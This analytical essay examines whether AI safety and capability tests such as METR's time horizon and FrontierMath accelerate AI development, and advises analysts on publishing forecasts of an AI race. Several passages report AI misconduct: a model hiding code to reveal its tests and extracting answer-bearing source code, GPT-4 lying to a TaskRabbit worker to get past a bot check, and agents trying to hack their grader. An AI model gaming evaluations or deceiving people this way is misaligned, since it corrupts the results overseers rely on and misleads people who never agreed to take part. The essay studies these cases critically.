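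Models can also learn to exploit the test. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass, and in one task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

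Some tests presented as measures of safety mostly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran many language models on ordinary capability tests and combined each model's results into one score. They then compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The two were closely correlated for many of the benchmarks, including one that checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A more capable model knows more facts, so it does better on that benchmark even if its developer has done nothing to make it more honest. The developer can then present progress in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. This criticism doesn't apply to METR's time horizon, because METR openly describes it as a measure of capability.

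### Who can see the questions

A dispute arose over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI introduced the test in November 2024, when leading models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work and could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and several said they might not have taken part if they had.

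Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted Epoch should have been more open, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch also withheld some solutions from OpenAI to check the company's results. The public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That doesn't prove OpenAI had trained on the problems, since OpenAI had tested a different version of o3 with more computing power. But a company that never trains on a set of problems can still use them to decide which training methods work best.

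Epoch made FrontierMath to track AI progress, not to detect danger. The contributors' complaint is still relevant to safety tests, because people who agreed to help measure AI may have helped a company improve it.

### A warning that sells

Anthropic published its score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam when it announced a new product. A test that its makers expected to be very hard is especially useful in such announcements because a good result on it is more impressive.

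METR's chart attracts even more attention. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says that on some days the whole technology world seems to be waiting for the chart's next update. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists cite the chart as proof that AGI is close, while people worried about safety cite it as proof that disaster is close. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely an AI takeover is. Sydney Von Arx of METR, whom Thompson quotes, thinks people are "reading too much into the graph".

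METR could have presented the same data less dramatically. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that the original study also separated tidy tasks from messier ones that resemble real work, and that no model completed more than 30% of the messier half. Transformer argues that the study would have had much less impact if METR had publicized that result instead.

According to Newsroom America, a METR study of Anthropic suggested that AI might be doubling the company's rate of progress, which caused fears that AI could fully take over its own improvement. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and an investor could read the study as a reason to buy them. Nobody has measured how much money such results attract, and investors probably learn more from a company's sales than from its test scores.

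### Drawing out a model's best performance

A test that understates a model's abilities gives false reassurance, so evaluators try to get the model's best performance, a practice called elicitation. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and returns the results of each action to it. METR tries out scaffolds on practice tasks before the real test. A better scaffold can make an existing model more capable without further training, and anyone who learns how it works can copy it.

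Safety evaluations may have helped spread methods for building AI agents in 2023. That March, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how Barnes's team had set up the model to run code and delegate work to copies of itself. About two weeks later, a programmer released Auto-GPT, a popular program that also let GPT-4 pursue goals by itself. There is no evidence that the report inspired it. In 2022, academic researchers had already published ReAct, a method of alternating reasoning with actions that METR still uses. METR's other scaffolds now include Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI sell, so evaluators often borrow from the companies instead of teaching them.

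Evaluators can also leave and use their skills to help train AI. In April 2025 Besiroglu and two other researchers from Epoch announced Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI to do people's jobs. Building such an environment takes much the same skills as building a test, since both need a realistic task and a reliable way to mark it.

### When the test itself goes wrong

To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, evaluators have to encourage it to try. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of the model alongside the final one. If a version without the usual guardrails leaked, it would help criminals more than the product on sale would.

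In the GPT-4 tests, the model told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The harm was trivial, but the worker had not agreed to take part. The OpenAI agents whose attack on Hugging Face alarmed Dario Amodei in 2026 also tried to hack the program grading them. A test of hacking ability puts a model in much the same position, with a goal, a grader and the tools to attack both. Running tests without an internet connection reduces this risk but makes them less like the conditions in which the danger would arise.

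### How close is the race?

Rivals can learn from a published result how far apart they are. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how they might act on that knowledge. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to a rival, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that lowering safety gains them little.

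The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams with the maximum enmity of 1, which means each team considers the other's success as bad as a disaster.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows nothing about either side's capability gives up some, but not all, of its safety for a better chance of winning. When μ is 1, it chooses a safety level of one half. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak, which becomes rare as μ grows. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.8 gives a 20% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% chance. Close races are more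 common than races between two weak teams when μ is large, so public knowledge is more dangerous in the lower rows.

This result depends on the enmity between the teams. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and μ at 1, making both teams' capabilities public reduces the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%. Two teams that don't much mind losing to each other are less inclined to cut corners when they find that they are close in capability.

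Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect the outcome. In its model, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and over 99% if m is 50. In the paper's main numerical example, which has high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. At lower values, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, and states that discover a wide gap between them cut fewer corners. Knowing neither state's capability is still never more dangerous than knowing only one's own.

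Emery-Xu and his colleagues illustrate this with the missile gap. If the sizes of the American and Soviet missile forces had been public, America's actual lead would have given its officials less reason to hurry. Their example of the opposite danger is Sputnik. Its public launch showed that the two countries were close, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. These cases show how the model's mechanisms could work, but they are too few and too carefully chosen to test the model.

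The models suggest that publishing AI results is safer if rivals can quickly copy each other, and riskier if a small lead soon becomes permanent, as people who expect AI to improve itself believe. Publication also matters less for an AI model already on sale, because competitors can test it themselves. An evaluator's report on an unreleased model may reveal a great deal. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard in a moderately hostile rivalry won't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. The laggard could learn from a published score that it has caught up.

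However, the teams in the first two models already know how dangerous the technology is at each level of safety. Real teams don't, and a test made for safety is supposed to help them find out. If a result convinces both teams that skimping on safety is riskier than they had thought, both should become more careful, but neither model includes this effect.

### The case for sharing

Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation from which METR emerged, made the best-known argument for publishing capability evaluations. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he claimed that sharing what models can and can't do significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if it attracts more investment. His argument also covered small improvements in agent design that evaluators could not easily separate from their results.

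One of Christiano's reasons was that developers and governments can prepare better for abilities they understand. The other was that faster progress in agents might be harmless or even helpful. If people neglect agents while models are weak, someone may later get a sudden jump in ability by building agents from much stronger models. He also hoped that agents would divide tasks into steps written in ordinary language, which people could read and check.

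A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* agreed that sharing this information was probably good on balance, but expected developers to train agents on whole tasks with reinforcement learning, which would make the agents' work harder to follow. The commenter was largely right. *METR time horizons now 10x year* links the faster growth in time horizons to spending on reinforcement learning. This weakens the argument that better agents are safer, but governments can still prepare better for abilities they know about.

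Other readers doubted that anyone had a workable plan for when a test found something dangerous. If they were right, publication would bring more investment and little extra safety.

### What companies did with the results

At least two companies did have a plan. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, including filters to block dangerous requests and stronger security against theft. In one of Anthropic's trials, people who used the model wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people with only the internet. Anthropic was not sure that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, but could not rule it out. That July, OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the product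 could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies had promised to add safeguards if a model reached a certain level, and their tests measured a danger that nobody would advertise. The time horizon and Humanity's Last Exam have no such threshold, and high scores on them help sell products. A test may therefore do more for safety if it measures a specific danger and its makers and the developers agree beforehand how to respond to each result.

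A reassuring result also helps a company release a model. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5 as a big step forward in assessing the risk of losing control of a new model. METR measured the model's capability, checked whether it was deliberately underperforming, and had OpenAI answer questions about whether the results could be misleading. Such checks become more important as models learn to recognise tests. METR also depends on the companies it evaluates. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

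The effect on regulation is harder to identify. The European Union's AI Act and a 2025 California law require the largest developers to assess dangerous capabilities or explain how they do so, but no particular test score is known to have persuaded lawmakers to pass either law.

### What would show that a test caused progress

The time horizon was rising years before METR measured it. Kwa and his colleagues calculated the trend back to 2019 by running older models on the tasks, and saw signs that it had accelerated in 2024. They published the chart in March 2025, so it cannot have caused the earlier rise or the acceleration. More computing power, better algorithms and reinforcement learning would raise the scores whether or not METR existed.

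As of early October 2026, METR had last updated its time horizons page on 8 May, and its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had produced no reliable number. Yet Amodei thought AI advanced unusually fast that summer. Companies have their own tests, so this shows only that a race can continue without new results from METR.

An experiment could separate a test's effect from these other causes. Suppose researchers secretly measure models on twenty skills and publish tests for ten of them, chosen at random. Two years later, they measure all twenty again, using new questions because a model could have memorised the old ones. If the average score rises from 20% to 60% on the published skills and from 20% to 50% on the others, publication accounts for ten of the forty points. Progress on the published skills might also improve the others, which would make the true effect larger than ten points.

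That experiment would not show whether publishing results makes companies race. To find out, researchers would need to see how companies changed their budgets, release dates and safety checks after a rival's result came out, and what they had planned beforehand. Embedded evaluators may be able to see such plans, but the companies could stop them from publishing what they find.

### The four questions

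Beliefs about capabilities could change how fast companies build AI and how careful they are, especially if they think a small lead will decide the race. A test can also affect progress without changing anyone's beliefs if developers train on it or on similar tasks.

People who could act on METR's results have taken them seriously, sometimes more so than METR's staff would like. Even experts revise their expectations because of them. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she had joined METR, so she knew how uncertain its result for Claude Opus 4.6 was, but the result still led her to write in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already seemed much too conservative (Cotra, 2026).

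The safeguards of 2025 are the clearest actions that followed from test results. Companies also advertise high scores and train their models on tasks like those in the tests, but they would want models that can program even without the tests. No company is publicly known to have sped up or cut corners because an evaluator's result showed that a rival was close.

Safety tests have probably sped up AI progress a little by giving developers targets and publicity, but money, computing power and reinforcement learning have sped it up much more. The tests for biological weapons have probably reduced the risk they were built to detect, because Anthropic and OpenAI added protections that they had tied to the results in advance.

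## How analysts should write about outcomes they want to avoid

Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to add safeguards if their tests for biological danger gave alarming results, so the testers knew roughly what a warning would lead to. Analysts who forecast a race between governments seldom have such a commitment from their readers. They must decide whether to publish a forecast and how to word it without knowing whether officials will respond by slowing down or speeding up.

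### Staying silent

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. Two of Bostrom's categories fit forecasts of a race. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a public but neglected idea. A norm hazard arises when information changes what people expect of each other and so moves a group to a worse equilibrium. In Bostrom's example of corruption, people benefit from being honest when most others are, but anyone who learns that the others take bribes has less reason to refuse them.

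These are reasons for silence, but Bostrom only lists the harms and does not weigh them against the benefits of knowing. His definition also covers only true information, and a forecast of a race is neither true nor false when an analyst makes it. An analyst who keeps the forecast secret prevents others from pointing out its errors.

Silence makes most sense when the analyst would be the first to raise an idea. Presidents and chief executives already discuss the AI race in public, so a careful analyst who says nothing now mostly leaves the subject to people who want a race. Trying to silence others can also backfire. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable. Silence is still sensible for details that would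 mainly help an attacker, such as the weak points of a particular data centre.

### Briefing officials in private

A private briefing lets an analyst explain the assumptions, answer questions and use secret evidence, and the rival may not hear of it. CDC staff briefed President Obama on Ebola before publishing their forecast.

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) explains why a public forecast can have more influence than its accuracy justifies. In the paper's model, many people each choose a number that they want to be close both to the truth and to what everyone else chooses. Each person has a private estimate of the truth, and they all see the same public forecast. Because everyone sees it, the forecast is also the best clue to what the others will choose, so people rely on it more than they would if they cared only about the truth.

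Each person gives the public forecast a weight of α / (α + (1 − r)β), where α is the precision of the public forecast and β is the precision of a private estimate. Precision is one divided by the average squared error. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching each other. The table assumes that r is 0.75 and that private estimates have an average squared error of 1.

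| Squared error of the public forecast | Weight people give it | Weight that would bring them closest to the truth | Squared error of their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | – | – | 1.00 |
| 8 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |

A poor public forecast therefore leaves people further from the truth than their own estimates alone would. Better private information always helps in this model, which is an argument for briefings.

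*The Economist* and others took the result as a warning to central banks not to say too much. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that the result mostly supports publication. Making a public forecast slightly more accurate does harm only if its squared error is more than eight times that of private estimates, and the threshold is even higher unless r takes the value most favourable to the warning. If people care at least as much about the truth as about matching each other, more accuracy never does harm. Svensson thought central banks, with their large research staffs, were very unlikely to be so much worse informed than a single firm.

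In their own *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions but noted that publishing a forecast at all is harder to justify than improving an existing one. In the table, the public forecast does more good than harm only if its squared error is below 2. As r approaches 1, it has to be about as accurate as the private estimates. They also considered cases where the public forecast and the private estimates share an error, as they do when conventional wisdom is mistaken. A central bank that shapes what markets believe, and then studies markets to learn about the economy, may see "merely its own reflection". An analyst who spends years briefing officials about a Chinese sprint and then cites the officials' worries as evidence of one makes the same mistake.

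Svensson's defence is weaker for a think tank than for a central bank, because an outside analyst may well know less about a rival's plans than governments, which have spies and satellites. But secret estimates can also be very inaccurate, as those of the Soviet missile force were.

The model also leaves out the main reason to speak publicly about a race. It assumes that matching other people's actions has no social value, but in the two-state game both sides gain if they come to expect restraint together. A private briefing to one government can't give both of them that expectation. Morris and Shin cite research finding that, in such games, sufficiently accurate private information leaves only one equilibrium, where shared knowledge would allow two. In the two-state game, the remaining equilibrium would normally be the race, because a state with no idea what its rival will do is safer racing.

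Claims made in private also go unchecked. Other experts could have challenged Sam Altman's reported 2017 warning to intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project if he had made it in public. A good compromise is to brief officials first on anything sensitive and then publish the reasoning, leaving out only the dangerous details.

### Naming the game and the tipping point

A forecast that two states will race is of little use if readers can't tell whether the states' expectations affect the outcome. The analyst should say which game the states seem to be playing and how likely each would have to consider a race before joining it. In the first section's assurance game, that tipping point was one in three. A government that knows its tipping point can check whether its own estimate is really that high, and its rival can work out how much reassurance to give.

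The tipping point depends on guesses about what winning, losing and disaster are worth. It is 10% in one example in Katzke and Futerman's paper and 89% in another. An analyst should give a range and say which assumption affects the tipping point most, usually the chance that a hurried project gets out of control. Publishing a tipping point is also risky, because an official whose estimate is already above it may take it as permission to race. Publishing it is still better than leaving the official to race on a hunch that nobody can examine.

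Thinking about equilibria also helps to test a proposed solution. The AI Futures Project calls this a sanity check in replies to readers of its blog. A plan is weaker if it works only when a major actor behaves against its incentives, though its author can still argue that the actor will do so. One reader objected that President Trump's decisions don't follow stable incentives, and that a personal insult from Xi Jinping could change American policy more than any payoff. The objection is a fair warning against assuming that payoffs alone determine what a government does.

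### Forecasting what depends on a choice

A conditional forecast describes what will happen if people make certain choices and if they don't. Epidemic modellers make forecasts like this. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published projections of the demand for intensive care beds in Britain under several policies. One graph showed demand far above the number of beds, even with the measures then planned, and the government changed its strategy immediately.

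van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, argue that the projections influenced the government's scientific advisers, then its policy, and perhaps also how individuals behaved. When the worst projections didn't come true, critics called such models too pessimistic. But a prediction describes what will happen, whereas a projection describes what would happen under stated assumptions. Britain's change of policy determined which projection applied, and it did not show that the others had been wrong.

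This defence, like the defence of the Ebola forecast, could excuse a bad model, so analysts should add short-term predictions that readers can check whatever the governments choose.

Conditional forecasts also have to account for their own effects. The Imperial model was especially sensitive to its assumption about how much social distancing would reduce contact, and frightening projections could change how carefully people kept apart. Similarly, a forecast of what China will do if America speeds up should include how America will respond to China's response.

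A conditional forecast that includes a better future needs to show how to reach it, which usually requires somebody to make a promise that others believe. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of statement about future interest rates. *Delphic* guidance only forecasts what the central bank will probably do, while *Odyssean* guidance commits the bank to doing it. The second term refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't leave his ship.

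Readers can confuse a forecast with a promise. In January 2012 the Federal Reserve said it expected to keep interest rates exceptionally low until late 2014. People had reason to spend less if this was a forecast that the economy would be weak for years, but more if it was a promise to keep borrowing cheap even after the economy recovered. *Forward Guidance and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) found that professional forecasters in 2011 and 2012 agreed that rates would stay low but disagreed about whether the Fed was making a forecast or a promise. Similarly, if an American official says that the United States will build superintelligence first, the Chinese government could take it as a forecast, a promise to voters or a threat. Analysts who quote such remarks should say which reading they adopt and why.

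Unlike Draghi, analysts have no policy to commit to, so they can offer only forecasts, or Delphic guidance. They should therefore name who would have to make the promise and what would hold them to it. Campbell and colleagues point out that a central bank has no way to bind itself to a promise. Once the promise has had the desired effect, the bank will be tempted to break it, and only concern for its reputation discourages it from doing so. A government that promised restraint and then came close to superintelligence would face a far greater temptation, so inspections matter more than declarations.

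Promises of this kind are also hard to invent in an emergency. In *The Future of Odyssean and Delphic Guidance*, Evans (2017) recalls proposing, as a Federal Reserve official in 2010, that the bank keep its interest rate at zero until prices reached the level they would have had under steady 2% inflation. His colleagues did not adopt the proposal, and Evans came to think it gave the public too much to absorb in the middle of a crisis. By 2017 Ben Bernanke, the Fed's former chairman, was proposing a similar rule that the bank would adopt in calm times and that would take effect automatically when the rate hit zero. Evans did not endorse the rule, but he argued for agreeing on such plans in advance. Money and Banking's *Thoughts on the FOMC's Monetary Policy Strategy Review* makes a related case for publishing how the Fed would probably react to specific unlikely but severe events. In AI strategy,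 an analyst could set out in advance what each government should do if inspectors found an undeclared data centre.

### Reporting what rivals say, do and want

People who judge one another only by public behaviour can all be wrong about what the others want. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found in 1993 that Princeton students thought other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they were themselves. The students could see one another drinking but could not see the doubts other students had about it.

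Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can change what they do. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most of them privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. In that half, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest.

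AI company leaders might have been in a similar position before September 2026, when several said publicly that they would prefer a slower pace. Governments are harder to survey, and their officials have reasons to lie. Even so, an anonymous survey of officials and scientists in both countries would be better evidence of what they want than each side's assumptions about the other.

The correction helped in Saudi Arabia because the truth was more encouraging than the men had thought. A survey of Chinese officials might instead show that most favour a sprint, and an analyst who would publish the result only if it were encouraging is biasing the forecast. But an analyst with several accurate facts to report doesn't have to start with the most alarming one, which is what the Petrified Forest's managers did.

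Analysts also need to go back to original documents. Bostrom describes drivers heading to a festival who reach a junction with damaged signs. Each has a two-thirds chance of remembering the correct way. If the first two turn the same way, the third should follow them even if he remembers differently, and so should everyone behind him. There is a one-in-nine chance that the first two are both wrong and everyone gets lost. Ten reports that China is racing may contain the evidence of only two, if the other eight analysts relied on what the first two wrote. A report that directly cites Chinese plans, budgets and construction adds new evidence.

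### Separating the forecast from the advice

The British government's scientific advisers gave more direct advice as the pandemic worsened. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose account van Basshuysen and colleagues use, describes three stages. At first the advisers listed what various measures could achieve without recommending a goal. By 9 March 2020 they were recommending a goal but leaving the choice of measures open. On 18 March, two days after they first discussed the Imperial projections, they told ministers that schools had to close. Birch thinks such blunt advice can be right in a fast-moving crisis, though perhaps not in normal times.

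Forecasts about superintelligence usually look years ahead, so analysts have time to separate the forecast from the advice. Readers can then accept one and reject the other. For example, someone who agrees that China may race could still prefer inspections to a Manhattan Project. Leaving out the advice also has a drawback, because many readers in Washington will assume that the United States should try to win the race. Publishing both in the same document under separate headings works best.

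Disclaimers and caveats, such as those in *AI 2027*, are less effective than analysts may hope. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that the team had told everyone that only a year or two was left, Kokotajlo replied that his median estimate for AGI had been 2028, and that he remembered Lifland's as 2030 or 2032. The reader answered that many people had still taken 2027 as a confident prediction, and suggested putting a tracker of the team's changing estimates on the front page. Analysts need to state important uncertainty in the title or the first lines.

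### Disclosing interests

Readers need to know whether an analyst owns shares in AI companies, hopes for a government contract or works for an organisation that raises money by warning about AI. A reader who kept in mind that the Air Force would operate most of the new American missiles would have seen its high missile estimates differently.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is a weak protection on its own. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, perhaps because they felt the estimators had been warned. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for this. An institute with a large stake in the answer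 should therefore also ask someone with no stake in it to check the forecast before publication.

### Should an analyst shade a forecast?

An analyst who thinks there is a 40% chance of a race might publish 25%, hoping that both governments will then hold back. *Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) discusses a similar choice, in which an economist expects a bank run and knows that saying so could start one. An economist who stays silent to protect the bank is already deciding what to report based on its effects, but speaking may ruin the depositors.

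The philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard argue that changing the world "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". They say that scientists who choose a model for its effects impose their own values on the public while appearing only to report the science, which denies voters and officials the chance to decide for themselves. Van Basshuysen and colleagues take a middle position. They would count a model's effects when judging afterwards whether it did good, much as people value a doctor whose warning made a patient give up smoking. But they would not let the hoped-for effects influence how scientists build or choose the model, a rule they call "no wishful modelling".

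van Basshuysen (2023), in *Austinian model evaluation*, later argued that changing the world can sometimes be a proper purpose for a model. His example is mechanism design, in which economists devise rules, such as those of an auction, that lead people to behave as intended. Everyone involved can know that this is the aim. Ortmann similarly argues that influencing people through a model need not involve deceit. He adds that a scientist sometimes cannot avoid making a choice for other people, and that it must then be possible to justify some choice.

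A related argument concerns inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because how much evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* places proposals of this kind among those for judging predictions by their likely consequences as well as their accuracy. An intelligence agency can reasonably warn its government about a 10% chance of a Chinese sprint, because missing one could be disastrous, but that doesn't justify reporting the chance as 30%.

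Winsberg and Harvard are right about the number itself. An official who reads 25% when the analyst believes 40% can't weigh the danger for herself, because the analyst has already decided for her. Ortmann is right that other choices remain. Analysts still have to decide what comes first in a report and how vividly to describe a disaster, and Bostrom notes that a vivid account can provoke reactions that a dry one would not. A reasonable test is whether the analyst would be willing to tell readers the reason for each choice. An analyst could tell them that the report opens with the inspection plan because most readers have never seen one, but not that it says 25% because they would overreact to 40%.

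The ten labs in the first section are a harder case, because a forecast of either 20% or 80% would have come true. A forecaster who published only the lower figure would say nothing false, but would hide from the labs that the outcome was up to them. The forecaster can avoid this deception by publishing both figures and explaining that each comes true if the labs believe it, but would lose some influence, since a nervous lab may remember only the 80%.

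### What if the rival really is racing?

Analysts who soften their warnings can lose credibility. If readers learn that an institute always takes 15 percentage points off its estimates, they will add 15 back. The softening then has no effect, and when the institute publishes an unsoftened estimate of 10%, readers take it to mean 25%. The best evidence that lost trust matters comes from warnings that looked too strong. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that scepticism about the Imperial projections may have been one reason why the British government resisted a short lockdown that its advisers recommended in autumn 2020.

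Shading a forecast could also leave a state unprepared. In the version of the two-state game where being left behind is worth −6, if there is a 40% chance that the rival will race whatever happens, racing is worth 2.6 on average and holding back is worth 0. A government that believed a reassuring forecast of 10% would hold back and end up 2.6 worse off on average than if it had raced. British leaders made a similar mistake about Hitler's aims in the 1930s.

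These arguments are strong against shading but much weaker against conditional forecasts. In a conditional forecast, the analyst keeps the 40% and estimates how much of it depends on what the other state does. If none of it does, the analyst should say so and drop the hopeful alternative, because presenting two futures is misleading when only one can happen.

A state can also prepare for a rival's sprint without starting its own. It can protect its models from theft, watch for new data centres and plan how it would catch up. If these steps raised the value of being left behind from −6 to 0, the state could safely hold back until the chance of a race reached one in three, instead of one in nine. Some precautions, such as moving data centres underground, might alarm the rival, so analysts should recommend those least useful for an attack.

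### Rewriting one sentence

An analyst who wanted to avoid the race could replace "China will race to AGI, so the United States must get there first" with the passage below. The probabilities in it are invented.

> China's government is more likely to attempt a crash programme to build superintelligence if the United States starts one. Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but as of December 2026, Beijing's published plans concentrate on using AI across the economy, and there is no public sign that it is gathering the country's computing power for a single project. If Washington starts a crash programme, the chance that Beijing does so by 2030 is about 50%. If Washington holds back and the two governments inspect each other's largest data centres, the chance is about 15%. On these estimates, holding back is the better choice if a hurried project by either country carries a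 serious risk of disaster. That would change if the 15% estimate rose above 40%, and a huge undeclared data centre would be a reason to raise it. Washington should offer mutual inspections, protect American models from theft, and decide now how it would respond to a Chinese crash programme. An AI company pays for a fifth of this institute's work.

The passage replaces "China" with the government in one place and companies in another, because Alibaba can want AGI without Beijing having decided to rush to build it. It replaces "AGI" with superintelligence where it discusses the government, because people expect superintelligence to give the winner lasting dominance. It replaces "race" with a crash programme, which satellites could help to detect. The evidence comes with a date and includes facts on both sides.

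The largest change is replacing "will" with two probabilities, one for each choice America could make. In the version of the RAND game with a shared cost of 3, a state gets 6 if both countries hold back, 1 if only its rival accelerates, 5 if it accelerates alone and 3 if both accelerate. An analyst who gave China a 50% chance of accelerating whatever America did would value holding back at 3.5 and accelerating at 4, and would recommend a race. If that chance is 15% when America holds back and 50% when it accelerates, holding back is worth 5.25 and accelerating is still worth 4. The original sentence leads to the wrong policy because it treats China's decision as fixed.

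The same calculation gives the tipping point of 40%, at which holding back is also worth 4. The proviso about disaster is needed because, if the shared loss were 1 instead of 3, accelerating would be worth 6 and holding back 5.55. A reader who thinks the danger is small should therefore reject the conclusion. The passage includes this condition, so an official who disagrees can see exactly which assumption they dispute.

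The revision replaces "So the United States must get there first" with a separate recommendation, because that conclusion never followed from the forecast. The new advice describes how both governments could reach the better outcome and how Washington could prepare for the worse one. The last line lets readers consider whether the institute's funder would gain from the advice.

The new version is more than ten times as long as the old one. Many officials will hear only its first sentence, from an aide or a journalist, so that sentence has to contain the condition.
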